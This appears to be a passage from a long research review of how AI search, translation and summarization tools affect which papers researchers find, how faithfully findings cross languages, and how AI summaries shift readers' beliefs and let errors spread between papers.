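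Authors whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing changed in a similar way. Compared with other authors, they became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and their references were about four and a half months newer and no more highly cited. But people who use AI to write an abstract may not use it to find papers, and Bing's visitors include people who ignored the chatbot. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to show cause and effect. Their data end in June 2024, before deep research agents, so current tools could have a different effect.

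AI search could plausibly widen what researchers read. Searching by meaning can find relevant papers that use different terms from the query, and an agent can follow chains of references that a person wouldn't have time for. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a deep research system that found about ten times as much of the relevant literature as a simple keyword search. Even if a model favors well-known papers among its results, it may still cite work that the researcher would never have found.

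AI tools should also be compared with researchers working without AI, whose citations are far from even-handed. In Hao and colleagues' data, citations to papers that didn't use AI had a Gini coefficient of 0.690, where 0 means every paper gets the same number of citations and 1 means one paper gets them all. In the language-processing papers, 7 to 10% of the authors' citations were to themselves or direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% of the models'. A model might therefore direct researchers away from their own circle's work and towards the papers that models recommend to everyone else.

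### How to tell good judgment from monoculture

Models may agree because they all choose the best papers, which wouldn't be a fault. Alemohammad and colleagues found that the experts' choices overlapped with the models' no more than chance would predict. This counts against that explanation, but too much of the evidence depends on one person. Chupilkin's results are also inconclusive. The model's choices had a correlation of only 0.29 with real citations, but citations are a poor measure of quality, and those papers were at most 21 months old.

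A better study would use papers published after the models' training ended, so that no model could have learned which ones became famous. Several experts would rate each paper for relevance and rigor. The researchers would then assign citation counts to the papers at random and have both the models and a larger group of experts choose from the same sets. If the ratings explained most of the agreement between models, that agreement would largely reflect good judgment. If the models chose papers more often when they were shown with high counts, apparent fame would be influencing their choices. Any agreement that neither the ratings nor the counts explained would be the best measure of monoculture.

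Even that study wouldn't show whether the models' preferences influence the researchers who use them. To test that, someone would have to randomly assign researchers to ordinary search, a single AI tool or a choice of several, give them all the same question, and count how many papers their finished reviews had in common.

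## What do AI translation and search do to research in other languages?

The full report of the Lisbon melatonin trial is in Portuguese. A hospital manager in Osaka can now attach it to a chatbot and read it in Japanese within minutes, but only if the manager knows the trial exists. A manager who just asks the chatbot about melatonin and night work may get an answer that relies on English-language studies, much like the answer a colleague in Chicago would get.

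AI translation opens papers to people who couldn't read them before, but shared AI tools may give every language community the same English-centred selection of papers, in similar wording. The evidence on translation is fairly good for widely used languages. There is less evidence about which papers the tools select, and most of it is indirect.

The share of research published in languages other than English depends on the field. Kleidermacher and Zou (2025) write in *Science Across Languages* that around 98% of peer-reviewed articles are in English. That figure comes from a study of Web of Science, an index that covers mostly English-language journals, so the true share is probably lower. In biodiversity conservation, up to 36% of studies are in other languages, according to an estimate that Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020) cite in *Ignoring non‐English‐language studies may bias ecological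 meta‐analyses*.

### Whole papers in 28 languages

Kleidermacher and Zou had GPT-4o translate published articles from English, usually about five paragraphs at a time, with the full original in the prompt for context. They tested translations of six articles, on subjects from medicine to archaeology and quantum optics, in 28 languages. GPT-4o wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about each original, covering its results, figures and tables, and answered them from the translation alone. The researchers used only articles on which GPT-4o scored zero without the text.

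GPT-4o's average score on the translations was 95.9%, ranging from 91.7% for Tamil to 98.0% for Swedish. It scored 97.3% on the English originals, 1.4 points higher. That gap may overstate the effect of translating the texts, because the researchers had also translated the questions. When they left the questions in English, the average rose to 97.2%.

But the quiz can miss translation errors, because the same model translated the articles, wrote the questions and answered them. It may have answered correctly despite a clumsy term that would confuse a person. Google Translate scored 95.8%, so either it was just as good or the quiz was too easy to show the difference. Most numbers were probably translated correctly, since many questions were about results and tables, but Kleidermacher and Zou didn't score numbers or hedges separately. A translation could change the Lisbon trial's "may help"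 to "helps" without lowering its score.

They also asked 15 researchers to read their own papers in their native languages. Fourteen found few or no problems with the information, and 13 thought that other scientists would understand the key ideas. These researchers are well placed to spot errors, but less able to judge whether a newcomer could follow the text, because they already know what it is supposed to mean.

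Technical terms caused more trouble. GPT-4o translated "edge coupling", a term from optics, into French as *couplage par bord*, where the usual phrase is *couplage par la tranche*. Two authors found the same term translated differently in different parts of a paper, probably because the model had translated the paper in chunks. Five authors complained that it had translated terms that scientists in their language prefer to leave in English. In Spanish, for example, it translated the energy "gap" of physics as *brecha*, although many Spanish-speaking scientists just say "gap".

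Five of the authors compared a full translation with one that kept some English terms, and three preferred the one with English terms. Scientists writing in other languages therefore use English vocabulary partly by choice. It is speculation, but a widely used model could still spread its own odd phrases if, for example, thousands of French students first learned the term for edge coupling as *couplage par bord*.

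### Harder texts and stricter marking

*DiscoX* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and Peking University, had much less favorable results. It consists of 200 long Chinese and English texts, 121 of them from academic papers. Experts listed terms and phrases that each translation had to get right, and an AI judge deducted points from 100 for each error. GPT-5 scored 76.7, compared with 80.2 for a human expert, and most models scored below 60. GPT-4o scored 21.7 when it translated into Chinese, though its Chinese translations averaged at least 91.7% on Kleidermacher and Zou's quiz.

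Much of that difference comes from the marking. A wrong word or phrase typically loses five of the 60 points for accuracy, so a dozen such errors would lose all 60. The researchers also kept only texts on which two leading models had each failed at least eight of the experts' checks. Some errors wouldn't mislead anyone about a finding. For example, GPT-5 lost points for translating a saying of the ancient philosopher Han Feizi with a similar folk proverb instead of the classical wording.

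Omissions are more serious. Models that reason before answering translated worse than versions of the same models that don't, partly because they sometimes summarized the text instead of translating it. One shortened a paragraph on handling service incidents to a single sentence and dropped the point that every team involved needs to understand the process. A reader who takes that sentence for a full translation has no reason to look for the missing part.

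Scores also depend on how the test is run. In December 2025, the researchers repeated it with more detailed instructions and a different AI judge, and DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 46.1 to 73.9. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 75.8, though it was also the judge. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between humans and machines may have closed since.

In the original test, the systems averaged 61.4 when translating into English and 39.9 when translating into Chinese. This suggests that AI translation helps English speakers reading Chinese research more than it helps Chinese speakers reading English research.

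### Languages with little training text

The same imbalance appears in African languages. Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026) tested translation between English and Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yorùbá and isiZulu in *AfriScience-MT*. They had planned to use whole papers, but professional translators said scientific text took them up to ten times as long as general text. So science communicators wrote plain-language summaries of 230 papers, and the translators worked from those, coining scientific terms where none existed.

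When translating whole summaries, GPT-5.4 averaged 51.1 into English and 45.4 out of English on COMET, software that estimates translation quality. These scores aren't percentages of correct text. GPT-4o averaged 38.4 into English and 25.9 out of it, so newer models have improved more at translating out of English, which was the weaker direction.

Wrong translations made up 77 to 80% of the accuracy errors, omissions 13 to 17%, and invented additions 5 to 7%. Most often, the model replaced a specialized term with a generic or incorrect one. AI judges counted these errors, and no human experts scored the models' output. Some of the "wrong" terms may be reasonable alternatives, since the translators had only just coined the terms counted as correct.

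A small, specialized model did almost as well as the large ones on single sentences. A version of NLLB, an open translation model, scored 67.3 after training on the project's own translations, compared with 68.3 for GPT-5.4. Training it on news instead lowered its scores by 5 to 10 points. Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that these languages most need translated science, rather than larger models. Translated science would also let a language community choose its own scientific terms before a general chatbot sets them by default.

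The gap between these languages and English depends on the test. On the quiz, Tamil was only 5.6 points below the English original. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested models by having them translate English texts into other languages and back, then comparing the result with the original. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on widely used languages but below 50 on languages with little training text. The usual threshold for a faithful translation is 80. Only a fifth of the texts were research abstracts. A text could also pass through several languages before returning to English, so a single translation of a paper would probably lose less.

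Fluency makes these errors hard to notice. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examined translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen and found that critical errors clustered around rare technical terms, such as the names of diseases and body parts, even in otherwise adequate passages. Galen is an extreme case, but modern papers in less-used languages also contain rare terms, which are often the subject of the paper. Few tests so far have used real papers in such languages. *CRITICS* (2026), which describes a project on translating scholarly texts into Lithuanian and Basque, points out that earlier findings come from benchmark data.

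### Translating more than once

A finding can cross between languages several times, for instance when someone translates an English summary of the Lisbon trial into Japanese. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case, in which two small models translated short passages from news stories, books and film scripts into another language and back 100 times. Passages lost facts fastest through Thai and much more slowly through French. With Llama 3.1 8B, news stories lost facts about 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French.

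In one story, a lorry driver was originally fined after his load fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After the story had been translated into Thai and back ten times, it described a bus receiving a $50,000 fine. After 50 times, the bus received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 remained through all 100 rounds, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout, so checking only that the numbers matched would have missed most of the errors.

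In practice, nobody translates a paper 100 times, and the models tested were weak ones from 2023 and 2024. After two rounds, the story was still essentially right, although "worth £50,000" had become "worth up to £50,000". Changes also built up more slowly when the models had stricter instructions and chose words less randomly.

### Which language does a tool cite?

A good translation doesn't help if the tool leaves out the paper. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a document's language affects how well models cite it. They took everyday questions from a Reddit forum and had OpenAI's o3 write short reports with citations, using English documents that answered the questions. They then gave six open models sentences from those reports and checked whether each model would cite the right document. Finally, they replaced that document with a machine translation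 and left the others in English.

The table shows how often four of the models cited the right document, in percent.

| Language of the document | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.9 | 86.2 | 83.0 | 60.0 |
| French | 77.4 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 48.5 |
| Chinese | 74.1 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 46.3 |
| Bengali | 68.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 27.2 |
| Swahili | 67.3 | 74.0 | 54.7 | 22.4 |

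All six models did worse in all eight other languages, even though the content was the same, but I hesitate to call this a preference.

o3 wrote its sentences from the English documents, so the English version of a source shares more words with the sentence and is easier to match. Poor machine translation could also explain part of the drop, especially in Swahili. The models often cited English documents that were irrelevant to the question, which is stronger evidence of a preference for English.

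Search can also put papers in other languages at a disadvantage. Ki and colleagues cite earlier studies in which multilingual search systems favoured widely used languages such as English. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) proposes measuring this preference by translating a passage into the language of the query and seeing how far its rank shifts. If the Lisbon trial rose from 80th place to fifth once it was in English, its original language would have been lowering its rank.

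Ki and colleagues found that models favour documents in the same language as the query. *Not All Languages are Equal* (2024) found that models given conflicting documents tended to favour the English ones, but GPT-4o's preference for the language of the question could be even stronger. Asking in Portuguese might therefore help a tool to use the Lisbon trial. It could also mean that people in Lisbon and Osaka get different answers to the same question because they asked in different languages.

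These experiments measured which documents a model uses when it already has documents in several languages, and they used general questions rather than research papers. We can only infer that researchers in Lisbon, Osaka and Chicago end up reading the same papers, based on these results and on the preferences that models share among English-language papers. We can also only infer that their wording converges, based on a few mistranslated terms. Measuring either would require putting the same research questions to the same tools in several languages and comparing the papers, conclusions and terms in the answers.

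### Rice fields with and without the Japanese studies

Leaving out studies in other languages can reverse a review's result. Konno and colleagues reanalyzed a meta-analysis of how abandoning rice fields in Japan affects biodiversity. Six studies were in English and 25 in Japanese. The English studies alone showed a positive average effect, while all the studies together showed a negative one.

The English studies weren't necessarily wrong. Almost all the research on plants, amphibians, fish and complex landscapes was in Japanese. Once Konno and colleagues accounted for the type of species or landscape, the difference between the English and Japanese results was no longer significant. They suggest that international journals may consider such local studies too specific. An AI tool that found only the English studies could summarize and cite each one accurately and still lead a conservation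 manager to conclude that abandoning rice fields is good for wildlife.

The reanalysis covered only four meta-analyses, and the difference between languages varied in size and direction. In one on how light affects the lifespan of leaves, the effect looked 7% stronger in the English studies alone than in all the studies combined. In one on forest thinning, the Japanese studies that reported enough detail showed larger effects than the English ones, possibly because some of the Japanese studies had treated related measurements as independent. Reviewers who add studies in other languages therefore still need to judge their quality.

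The evidence from medicine is also mixed. Konno and colleagues cite earlier medical research in which positive results were more likely to appear in English. *Language bias in orthodontic systematic reviews* found the opposite tendency across 14 meta-analyses. Effects were about 0.29 standard deviations larger in the non-English studies, but the confidence interval ran from 0.05 smaller to 0.63 larger. In some of those meta-analyses, using only English studies made the combined effect substantially smaller.

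Human reviewers already leave out most research that isn't in English. Konno and colleagues found 40 ecological meta-analysis articles by teams with a member at a Japanese institution, and 36 of them used only English-language studies. AI translation could make it much cheaper to include studies in other languages, if someone searches for them.

### arXiv's rule on English versions

Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has required authors to submit papers in English or with a full English translation. Previously, an English abstract was enough. Feder (2026) reports in *Physics Today* that about 1% of arXiv's roughly 24,000 monthly submissions are in other languages. arXiv's advisers gave two main reasons for the change: moderators can't judge papers they can't read, and English versions reach more people.

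arXiv, which announced the rule on 21 November 2025 according to Slator, accepts machine translations as long as they are faithful to the original. Ralph Wijers, who chairs its editorial advisory council, advises authors to check them. AI translation is "good but not good enough", Wijers told *Nature*, in a story that Slashdot relayed. Authors are the right people to do the checking, since they know what each term should mean, but those who most need a translation may be the least able to spot a subtle error in English.

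The rule probably helps search tools, because an English query can now match the full text of a French paper instead of only its abstract. But the tools may then work from the translation and could repeat any mistranslated terms in their summaries. This matters most in mathematics, where one wrong word can change a theorem. Much of the online opposition came from French mathematicians, and one commenter argued that people will read important articles in any language. Feder mentions a 2005 French paper on algebraic geometry that has 1,212 citations.

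SSRN has a stricter policy than arXiv. According to its help page, *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, it has refused all non-English submissions since 1 December 2025, even those with an English abstract. SSRN cites a rise in submissions and problems with research integrity. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says arXiv's rule should bring in more foreign-language papers, because moderators will be able to assess them from the translation. Wijers doesn't expect arXiv's rule to be permanent. Wijers told Feder that in about five years, software may be good enough for arXiv to translate papers on its website as people read them.

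## Do AI summaries change what readers believe?

A summary that overstates a finding does harm only if readers end up believing too much. Some readers may not notice that a "may" has become an "is", and others may discount what they read because they assume that every summary exaggerates. Most experiments have tested members of the public and found that the wording and emphasis of AI text shift their views, usually by a modest amount. It is less clear how far those results apply to researchers.

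### How far a belief should move

An example with invented numbers shows how much a distorted summary could matter to someone who takes it at face value. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that melatonin helps shift workers sleep. A new study then gets results that would be three times as likely if melatonin works as if it doesn't, so the study favors the claim 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is

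odds afterwards = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, which is odds of 3 to 7. A study that is 3 to 1 evidence for the claim should raise those odds to 9 to 7, or 56%. If a summary leaves out the study's hedges and limits and makes it look like 10 to 1 evidence, the odds become 30 to 7, or 81%.

A reader can also go wrong even when every summary is accurate. Suppose three AI tools each describe the same 3 to 1 study, and the reader mistakes their answers for independent evidence. The reader then multiplies the odds by 3 three times instead of once, giving 81 to 7, or 92%. The mistake is easy to make because different models tend to choose the same papers but describe them in different words.

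The table repeats the calculation for people who start out more doubtful or more convinced.

| Belief before | Study read correctly (3 to 1) | Study exaggerated (10 to 1) | Same study counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 59% |
| 30% | 56% | 81% | 92% |
| 80% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

The distortion hardly matters for someone who starts at 80%, because they end up close to certain in every column. Someone who starts at 5% should still doubt the claim after reading the study, but would think it more likely than not if they counted the study three times.

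Real readers don't do this arithmetic, and they may not trust the summary. Only experiments can show how much it changes their beliefs.

### One-sided summaries of search results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone with the same topic saw the same 12 results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Four-fifths of participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to mention only the benefits or only the harms. Each summary contained only information from the results.

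People who saw a summary of the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favorably, on a six-point scale, than people who saw no summary. Those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points less favorably. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average person who saw a favorable summary would have a better opinion of raw milk than about 60% of those who saw no summary. People who saw opposite summaries of the same 12 results ended up almost 0.8 points apart on average.

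Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries also changed people's intentions and support for policies, but this is clear only for the summaries of harms, which shifted both by about a third of a point. The summaries of benefits shifted intentions by 0.15 points and policy support by 0.06, which could easily be chance. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle slightly increased its effect on attitudes, but the difference was significant only for summaries of harms.

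These summaries resemble the literature review that accurately describes three favorable melatonin trials but leaves out the two largest. People in the experiment moved towards the summary's position even though the omitted evidence was on the same page. Readers of an AI-written review would usually have to search for that evidence themselves.

However, these participants had little reason to look closely. They couldn't click on the results, and the median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes. The researchers measured attitudes right afterwards, so the effect may have faded within days. They also asked whether drinking raw milk was good, beneficial and wise, which differs from asking whether a particular finding is true.

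### Hedges and detail

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured belief more directly. They asked 304 US adults to rate 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100 (certainly true, or complete agreement). Participants then read an AI response to each one and rated it again. Some responses gave one source and one fact, while others gave at least two sources, facts and statistics. Their tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). The AI was always right on the factual claims, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

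On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. More detailed responses moved people an estimated 3.7 points further. People were also more likely to change sides after a neutral response than after a hedged one, but emphatic responses had no significant advantage over hedged ones.

When AI summaries drop "may", they turn a hedged claim into a neutral one. Here, neutral wording moved people about 50% more than hedged wording did, and emphatic wording moved them no further. If the same is true of research summaries, a plain "melatonin improves sleep" may mislead more people than "undoubtedly improves sleep", which sounds like overselling. Plain claims are also the kind that models write most often.

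The comparison is inexact because the hedges in this experiment expressed the AI's doubts about its own answer. Readers may take "I'm not sure" as a warning about the chatbot, whereas the "may" in a summary of the Lisbon trial expresses uncertainty about melatonin. Readers could respond less to hedges about a finding.

A summary that leaves out a paper's numbers may be less persuasive, which would partly offset the effect of dropping its hedges. But deep research agents write reports full of sources and statistics, and the sources often don't support the claims they're cited for. Wu and colleagues varied sources, facts and statistics together, so they can't tell which of them persuaded people. If the mere presence of sources did, a citation that doesn't support its claim would persuade readers about as well as one that does, unless they checked it.

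In 19.3% of cases, participants moved away from the AI's position, partly because they had misread which side it was on. The share fell to 12.2% when Wu and colleagues instead counted moves away from the side participants thought the AI had taken.

### What readers take a generic to mean

Whether AI overgeneralization misleads readers depends partly on how they interpret generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". In *Generics in science communication* (April 2026), Peters, Chin-Yee and three colleagues tested how people interpret such claims.

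They wrote 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine in three versions each: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge. They then asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees how widely each finding applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each. The table shows how each group's ratings of the generics on five-point scales differed from the laypeople's.

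| Group | How widely the finding applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Other scientists | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| Other experts | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did and believed them less. Other scientists and other experts didn't differ significantly from laypeople. The study's researchers conclude that knowledge of the field, rather than scientific training in general, makes people cautious.

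That conclusion is less certain than it looks. The two groups without a significant difference had only 39 people between them, and the other scientists' ratings were closer to the psychologists' than to the laypeople's. The psychologists also rated the medical conclusions, but the main analysis doesn't compare their ratings of findings inside and outside their field. That comparison would have been a much better test of whether expertise protects people only within their specialty.

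Across all groups, readers rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than the generics for how widely the finding applied, so they do notice the difference in tense. Psychologists' ratings fell by about half a point more than laypeople's, because laypeople read even past-tense findings quite broadly.

An AI summary that changes "was effective" to "is effective" may affect an expert's reading more than a layperson's because experts, although more cautious to begin with, rely on the wording to judge how far a finding extends. However, participants may have rated how broad a sentence sounded rather than how broadly they believed the finding applied, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two.

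Human participants and ChatGPT-5 also chose the best way to report a significant result. Of the humans, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, often on the grounds that it is direct and easy for non-experts to use.

### Learning from an answer or from a search

Readers can hold correct beliefs and still know little about the reasons for them. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared people who learned about a topic from a language model's answer with people who used ordinary web search (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). Those who used a language model developed shallower knowledge, even when both groups saw the same core facts. Melumad and Yun think this is because a ready-made answer spares people the work of finding and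 combining sources.

infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants wrote advice based on what they had learned from AI or web search. Another 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had researched it. They found the advice written after AI use less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

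An older experiment used a task closer to research. In *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), 91 university students used either ChatGPT-3.5 or Google to investigate whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. The ChatGPT group found the task less demanding but inquired less deeply.

Effort may explain much of this, and people try harder when they care about the result. Melumad and Yun's participants received the same pay regardless of how good their advice was, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. A researcher whose next experiment depends on the answer has more reason to follow up the sources.

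Other evidence on learning is more favorable. *The calculator analogy* (2026) cites four meta-analyses from 2025 in which students who used language models generally learned more, with moderate to large effects on knowledge. These results don't contradict Melumad and Yun, who made a different comparison. Students have to do much more work with a tutor that explains material and sets exercises than with a finished summary. Together, the findings suggest that how people use a language model matters more than whether they use one.

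### Illusions of understanding

The most influential argument about how AI affects researchers' own understanding is in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a *Nature* perspective article by the anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett (2024). Their argument doesn't depend on AI tools making mistakes.

Messeri and Crockett start from the fact that nobody can know everything, so people rely on what others know. This works well, but it makes people overestimate their own knowledge. In one experiment they cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it works. In others, people who searched the internet for explanations and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew.

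Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists are especially likely to trust AI. Experiments suggest that people trust it more for tasks that seem objective, require careful thought or come with a heavy workload, and reading the scientific literature fits all three descriptions. Messeri and Crockett call the hoped-for tool that would search, evaluate and summarize the literature an "Oracle". It appeals because it seems tireless and less biased than a human reader.

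They describe three illusions that could follow. Under the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand something more fully than they do. A researcher who has read an AI report on melatonin might feel familiar with the evidence but be unable to explain why the trials disagree. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that AI tools can test. Under the illusion of objectivity, they assume that a tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, although it reflects its training data and developers. A researcher under this illusion would miss, for example, the shared preferences that lead models to cite the same papers.

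Messeri and Crockett see the overall danger as a science in which "we produce more but understand less". They don't expect better models to prevent this, because people may trust a more capable tool even more.

The argument lacks evidence on scientists, because the experiments on overestimated knowledge tested online participants, internet searchers and students rather than scientists reading AI summaries. Messeri and Crockett list, as a question for future research, whether expertise in a field protects people from these illusions.

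One good reply is that scientists had illusions of understanding long before they had AI. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that models which predict well make this worse by seeming to explain causes. Keil helped discover the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, in research that Messeri and Crockett rely on. The 2026 essay isn't written as an answer to them, but it suggests comparing AI summaries with abstracts and human-written reviews, because a researcher who skims one of those may feel just as well informed as one who reads an AI summary.

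*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a commentary on that essay, accepts that some illusions are unavoidable. It argues that researchers can avoid others by thinking carefully for themselves, and that they lose this protection when they hand the thinking to language models. The argument is reasonable if the model replaces thinking the researcher would have done, but it is weaker if the researcher would otherwise not have read about the topic at all.

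Melumad and Yun's results support only part of Messeri and Crockett's case. They suggest that AI answers leave people with shallower knowledge, but the participants reported this shallowness themselves, and someone who knows they have only a rough idea of a topic isn't under an illusion of understanding it. To show such an illusion, a study would have to compare how well researchers think they understand a literature with how well they can explain it, after reading either an AI summary or the papers.

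### From the public to researchers

Researchers can discount AI text only if they recognize it, which is hard. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning, 53 of whom had recently submitted or reviewed a paper in the field. The participants read machine-learning abstracts written by the papers' own authors, edited by Llama 3.1 8B, or written by Llama from the full paper.

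About half of the participants had to guess which kind they were reading. They got 35 of 98 right, about what chance would give. Of the 33 abstracts that the model had written entirely, they identified three and attributed 20 to humans alone. One participant praised an AI-written abstract's author as "a well educated researcher". Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and text from current models is unlikely to be easier to spot.

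The participants also didn't trust the AI-written abstracts much less than the human-written ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, those who had to guess the source gave the AI-written abstracts an average of 0.51 for trust and the human-written ones 0.38, and neither score differed significantly from neutral. Participants who knew the source trusted the AI-written abstracts almost the same amount, at 0.54, but trusted the human-written ones more, at 0.78. The ratings covered trust in both the research and the text. Akpinar and colleagues didn't test whether readers noticed errors or came away with false beliefs about the findings.

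The best evidence that wording changes experts' judgments is still the trial by Boutron and colleagues, in which spin modestly raised cancer researchers' ratings of a treatment in their own field. AI summaries tend to pass on such spin.

AI summaries probably change researchers' beliefs less in their own field. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people with strong initial beliefs shifted less, partly because someone who is already 95% confident and agrees with the AI can rise by only five points. But a sleep researcher who has read 50 trials of melatonin also has good reason to doubt a summary that doesn't fit them. The same strong beliefs could lead that researcher to dismiss an accurate summary of a surprising trial.

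Outside their specialty, researchers lose much of this protection. An economist who wants one sentence on melatonin for a paper about night shifts doesn't know 50 trials to compare it with. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that people trust AI more outside their own area, where they are also less able to tell when a result is too good to be true. Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic, but summaries of harms did not. The economist knows to ask about sample sizes and control groups but has to open the paper to check them, and few users of Asta's reports click through to a paper.

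The results for the public therefore seem a reasonable guide to how summaries affect researchers reading outside their field, but probably overstate the effect within it. This inference rests on several kinds of indirect evidence. In a direct test, researchers would read faithful and distorted summaries of papers inside and outside their field, then rate how likely each finding is to be true.

Even small effects could matter more for researchers than for the public, because researchers read many summaries on one question. Suppose a skeptic gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, then reads summaries of five independent studies that each favor it 2 to 1. The skeptic's estimate should rise to 63%. If the summaries make each study look like 3 to 1 evidence, an exaggeration few people would notice in any one summary, the estimate rises to 93%.

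## How do errors feed into later research, especially in AI safety?

A researcher who reads an overstated summary may repeat the overstatement in a paper, and an AI tool may then present that paper to someone else as evidence. Nobody seems to have traced a real error through this whole process, so the evidence comes from studies of the individual steps.

### From one paper to the next

Suppose a tool summarizes the Lisbon trial as "melatonin improves sleep in shift workers". An economist reads the summary and repeats the claim in the introduction to a paper on night work, citing the trial. The paper passes peer review and enters the databases that AI tools search. A year later, someone asks a tool whether melatonin helps shift workers. The economist's sentence almost repeats the question and appears in an open-access paper in English, so a search by meaning may rank it above the trial itself,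 which is in Portuguese and behind a paywall. The tool's report now has two sources for the claim, but both rest on the same trial of 140 nurses.

Several people could have stopped this. The economist could have opened the trial, although few users of Asta's reports click through to a paper. A co-author who knew sleep research might have objected. A reviewer could have checked the reference, but reviewers of an economics paper will mostly look at the economics. Reviewers at NeurIPS missed references to papers that don't exist, which are much easier to spot than a real paper cited without its limitations.

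Archives check papers even less. The arXiv page *Volunteer Moderators* describes a moderator's job as quick checks that a paper fits its subject area and would interest researchers. If a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it.

The second tool could also have followed the economist's reference back to the trial. Asta does this for some papers, but it uses only their abstracts. For the Lisbon trial, that would restore the word "may" but not the information about dropouts.

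Whether an error spreads or dies out depends on how many later papers pick it up and how many of those someone corrects. If each wrong paper leads *n* other authors to repeat the claim, and checks catch a share *c* of them, the number of new wrong papers per old one is

R = n × (1 − c)

As an example with invented numbers, if three authors pick up the claim from each wrong paper and checks catch half of these repeats, each wrong paper leads to an average of 1.5 more (R = 1.5). The fifth round alone then produces between seven and eight wrong papers. If checks catch three-quarters, R is 0.75 and the error fades. Checks can therefore miss some repeats, as long as they keep R below 1. AI tools could push R in either direction, because they make claims easier to find and repeat but also easier to check.

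These checks work only if readers can still find the original paper and compare claims against it. In Alemohammad and colleagues' simulation, AI-written papers crowded the real ones out of view.

### A hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested what happens when a model passes on a text many times with no person in between. They wrote a 195-word news story about an invented plan to renovate three public libraries, and marked 26 details in it, including names, dates, percentages and quotes. They gave the story to Gemini 3.0 Flash with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then gave the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran this chain 100 times.

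On average, the final version of the story kept 8.8 of the 26 details and was about 50 words long. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Every final version named the city, but only 30% still included the council's 6–3 vote. Hedges disappeared fastest, with half gone after one step. When the researchers asked the model to write the last version for a human reader, almost none of the lost details came back, because the model had only the shortened text.

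The result for hedges is weaker than it sounds, since only two of the 26 details were hedges. In one, a councilman warned that the budget was "likely to increase", and in the other, the mayor acknowledged concerns about other priorities. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that such chains inflate certainty by dropping the "likely" and keeping the claim. But the claims they tracked disappeared as quickly as the hedges did. The model may have dropped the councilman's whole objection, as a review can leave out a study that disagrees with the rest.

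In a separate experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely tentative to absurdly certain. The versions scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 rounds of AI rewriting, all ten scored around 4.4, with the tentative versions rising by up to 1.8 points and the assertive ones falling by up to 2.6. This counts against the idea that repeated AI rewriting makes claims more and more certain. But if the same happens to research findings, tentative and firm results would end up sounding about equally certain, and readers would find it harder to tell them apart.

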